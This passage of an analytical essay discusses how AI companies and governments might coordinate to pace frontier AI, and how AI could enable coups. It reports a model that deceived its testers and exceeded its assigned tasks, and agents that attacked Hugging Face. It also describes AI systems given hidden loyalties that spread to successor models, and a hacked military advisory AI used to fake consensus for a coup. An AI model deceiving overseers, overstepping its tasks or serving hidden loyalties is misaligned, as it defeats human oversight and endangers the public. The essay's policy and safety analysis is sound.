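In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model had tried to deceive them and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

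So OpenAI noticed a problem and acted on it internally. In the earlier test, p didn't matter because the company needed nobody else to act. The cost, c, was also fairly low. No customers relied on the model yet, and OpenAI still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. The decision would have been much harder if hospitals and ministries had been using the model for a year.

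Cancelling a release also doesn't switch a model off, since companies use models internally before releasing them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many people who work at OpenAI or Anthropic no longer think it is safe to release the strongest models their companies have built, and that some want to stop training new ones. A misaligned model that helps build its successors could do a lot of harm without being released.

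Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage, delaying the first main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half the lead.

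### Rivals that have to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it later reached 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed.

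One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that others know it. He also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what each company would do if its rivals slowed down. Suppose two companies each get 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets only 6, because the danger reduces what the winner gains. Each company should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. In that case, common knowledge could be enough to lead both to slow down.

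But if racing ahead brings 10, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and learning that the other is worried changes nothing. A penalty of 2.5 for racing would reduce that 10 to 7.5, which is less than 8, so slowing down would be worthwhile whenever the rival was more than 50 percent likely to slow down too. The penalty works only if somebody can tell who is racing.

Amodei's proposals would provide both the checking and the penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

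The three steps of his plan require different actors. A single company can give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democracies can agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though some of this is legally difficult without government support. Democratic governments can try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it cannot take the other two steps alone.

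Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Legislatures often take longer than that, so this doesn't show that governments won't act. Still, if Amodei's forecast was right, eleven weeks was between a fifth and two-fifths of the time available.

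On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. As VandeHei and Allen describe the proposals, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Anthropic meanwhile adopted an experimental 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone. We would expect roughly this from a company that thinks waiting is right but can't be sure its rivals will wait too.

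David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make small custom models can't. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. An evaluation programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Exempting small developers would solve this problem, but safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

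*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had raised a different objection in September, when he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that they don't, at least for short delays. For longer ones, the answer depends on whether a company that slows down alone loses its lead to someone less careful.

The people giving the warning also have their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports much of the proposed law but objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to set a good example, the company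 draws others into the race. Curi (2026) writes in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, whom it had come to see as a political liability.

Opposition parties have similar trouble getting people to believe their warnings about an incumbent. The similarity is only partial, because a slowdown would also cost Anthropic money, and people from several competing firms signed the July statement.

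Governments had also made promises. On 9 November, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signers, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

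The declaration is stronger on noticing problems than on acting together to address them. The signers agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to share timely information about serious incidents, including ones in which people lose control of an AI. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, but a company can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. The text sets no deadlines and no shared limit on risk. It has no bright line, such as a test result at which every signer has to stop. Developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so signers could easily disagree about whether one of them has broken that promise.

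### Rulers who no longer need helpers

An AI-enabled power grab is a seizure of power by people who use AI in place of human helpers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that replacing those helpers would remove one of the main limits on rulers. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or tell a journalist. If AI systems loyal only to Castillo had replaced the ministers and soldiers who abandoned him in 2022, his speech might have worked.

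Davidson and colleagues consider AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers. They describe two ways such systems could end up serving one person. The loyalty might be open, for example if an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power, and the makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The loyalty might also be secret. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to make the next generation covertly loyal to the executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until some of them are running military equipment.

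A small group might also keep the most capable AI systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into other people's computers. The group would not have to automate a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters stopped the other units from intervening.

Citizens facing such a ruler could coordinate perfectly and still lose. The earlier test, p × V > c, assumes that resistance works if enough people join. To drop that assumption, let q be the chance that it works even then. Resisting now pays when

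p × q × V > c

With V at 10, c at 3 and q at 0.8, a person resists if p is above 0.375. If q falls to 0.2, resisting isn't worthwhile even for someone who is certain that everyone else will join, because 1 × 0.2 × 10 is 2, which is less than c. Speeches, petitions and bright lines all work by raising p, so they can't solve the problem when q is this low.

Strikes show how q might fall. Suppose 60 percent of a government's human staff stop work. The government loses 60 percent of its labour if people do all the work, but only 6 percent if AI does nine-tenths of it, in which case it can probably wait for the strikers to give up. Davidson and colleagues add that governments funded by oil or minerals often neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and that taxes on AI companies might have the same effect.

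Even Maduro had to keep the army's officers on his side, but a ruler with a loyal AI army wouldn't have to. This would be an extreme form of the explanation that opponents lack the means to resist.

The argument depends on AI being more obedient than people, which isn't certain. Human refusal has been an unreliable safeguard, and AI systems trained to follow the law might have refused Fujimori and Serrano on the first night of their self-coups, when their armies did not. Davidson and colleagues accept that AI won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they expect pressure for it to follow the law. But they worry that leaders will push for loyalty instead, and that people will look less closely during a war or another emergency.

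Even law-abiding AI would change the odds that someone refuses an order, because copies of one model are likely to decide alike. If a thousand officers each make up their own minds, some will probably refuse, whereas a thousand copies of the same model may all refuse or all obey. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how well the model's developers had tested it.

### Whether people could still understand and organise

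AI could also weaken resistance earlier, while people are still working out what is happening and who else objects. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, which discourages opposition. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a group of officers hacks the AI system that most of the military consults for advice, and has it tell everybody at once that the coup has broad support. The other officers then share a false belief that their colleagues have accepted the coup, so they become much less likely to resist, even though hardly anyone supports it.

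A less dramatic danger is that AI would let governments make fuller use of powers they already have. Most governments don't have the staff to enforce every law against everyone. With cheap AI labour, a government could examine every tax return its opponents had ever filed, which would raise c for anyone with something to lose. Each resulting prosecution might be sound, but the government would be abusing its power by sparing others who had broken the same laws, as in the libel suits and tax cases that Varol described.

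The same abilities could also help people who oppose a power grab. In 2011 the Venice Commission's opinion on Hungary's new constitution had no official Hungarian translation. A Hungarian with access to a good AI system could now get a translation in seconds and ask what the opinion meant for pensions. A Pole could have asked how the law on judges' retirement and the law on the judicial council would work together. AI can also compare thousands of tax cases much faster than journalists can, to check whether the government's friends escape prosecution.

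AI could help people organise as well. Suppose that the twenty households, most of them waiting for others to sign the petition, had each privately told a trusted program how many signatures they needed to see. The program would have found straight away that all twenty were willing to sign together, because none of them needed more than nineteen others. It could then have announced this without revealing who had been hesitating. (That takes very little intelligence. The hard part is finding a program that everyone trusts, since the chair would love to see the list.)

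Which effect is stronger probably depends on who has the best systems. Davidson and colleagues think that different groups could keep each other in check if everyone had access to them. They see the danger in a few people having much better AI than everyone else. Wide access is still a limited safeguard, because a clear explanation won't sway voters who already understand the power grab and accept it, and people can also ask an AI to help justify what their own side has done.

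### What the proposed remedies would change

Most of the proposed remedies help with one part of the problem and leave the others much as they were.

| Remedy | Noticing the power grab | Agreeing when to act | Having the power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Main benefit | Little, unless a failed audit has a fixed consequence | Little, unless someone can block the model |
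| AI bound to follow the law | Some, if it reports illegal orders | Clear for openly illegal orders, poor for lawful steps | Restores the possibility of refusal |
| Shared access to advanced AI | Some, since more people can check | Little | Main benefit |
| Commitments made in advance | Little without outside inspection | Main benefit | Depends on who can enforce them |

This kind of audit looks for hidden aims in a model. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code its developers used. They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of each model right after training, which would show whether anyone altered it later but wouldn't reveal a loyalty added during training. Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking, and so could miss a well-hidden loyalty. Even a good audit can have no effect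 if it isn't binding, as happened with many of the Venice Commission's warnings.

Requiring AI to follow the law would help most against sudden, illegal seizures of power, and much less against executive aggrandizement. An AI that obeyed every Hungarian law could have drafted Orbán's constitution. The law may also be in dispute just when it matters most, as it was in Tunisia in 2021. Davidson and colleagues recognise that some dangerous steps are legal, and propose a separate rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. That rule would be hard to apply, because the system would have to decide, for example, whether Poland's lower retirement age for judges was a partisan act.

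Sharing access to AI would give more people the means to resist a ruler, but the same capabilities could also help terrorists. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share strategic planning ability widely, give hacking ability first to the people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee military research. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. If each of three suppliers independently has a 10 percent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems, the chance that all three have is one in a thousand. But the chance that at least one has is 27 percent, so the extra suppliers help only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised ones. And if all three suppliers rely on the same company's AI to design their systems, a single hidden loyalty could spread to all of them.

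Commitments made in advance can provide the clear threshold that the Paris Call lacks. If a rule requires companies to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, anyone with access can easily check whether they complied, and the answer is hard to dispute afterwards. Contracts between AI companies and governments could also limit how officials use AI, and neither side could change those limits alone.

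Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader might remove many of these protections. But they argue that other powerful people would resist some of the removals, and that many leaders are opportunists who would never plan to seize power but might do so if it were easy. Little and Meng's figures on term limits give this some support. Most leaders who reached a limit made no serious attempt to get around it, but more than half of the attempts succeeded, so a clear rule seems to work more by discouraging attempts than by stopping them.

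Some remedies for misaligned AI could also make a human power grab easier. When a company keeps a dangerous model off the market, the few people who can still use it gain an advantage. Merging the leading companies into one government project would end the race between them and leave more time for safety work, but it would put the most capable AI under a single command. A government that can block training could use that power against companies that refuse to help the incumbent. Giving outside auditors and legislators from every major party access to the models that companies withhold would ease this conflict, although each additional person with access might leak or misuse the models.
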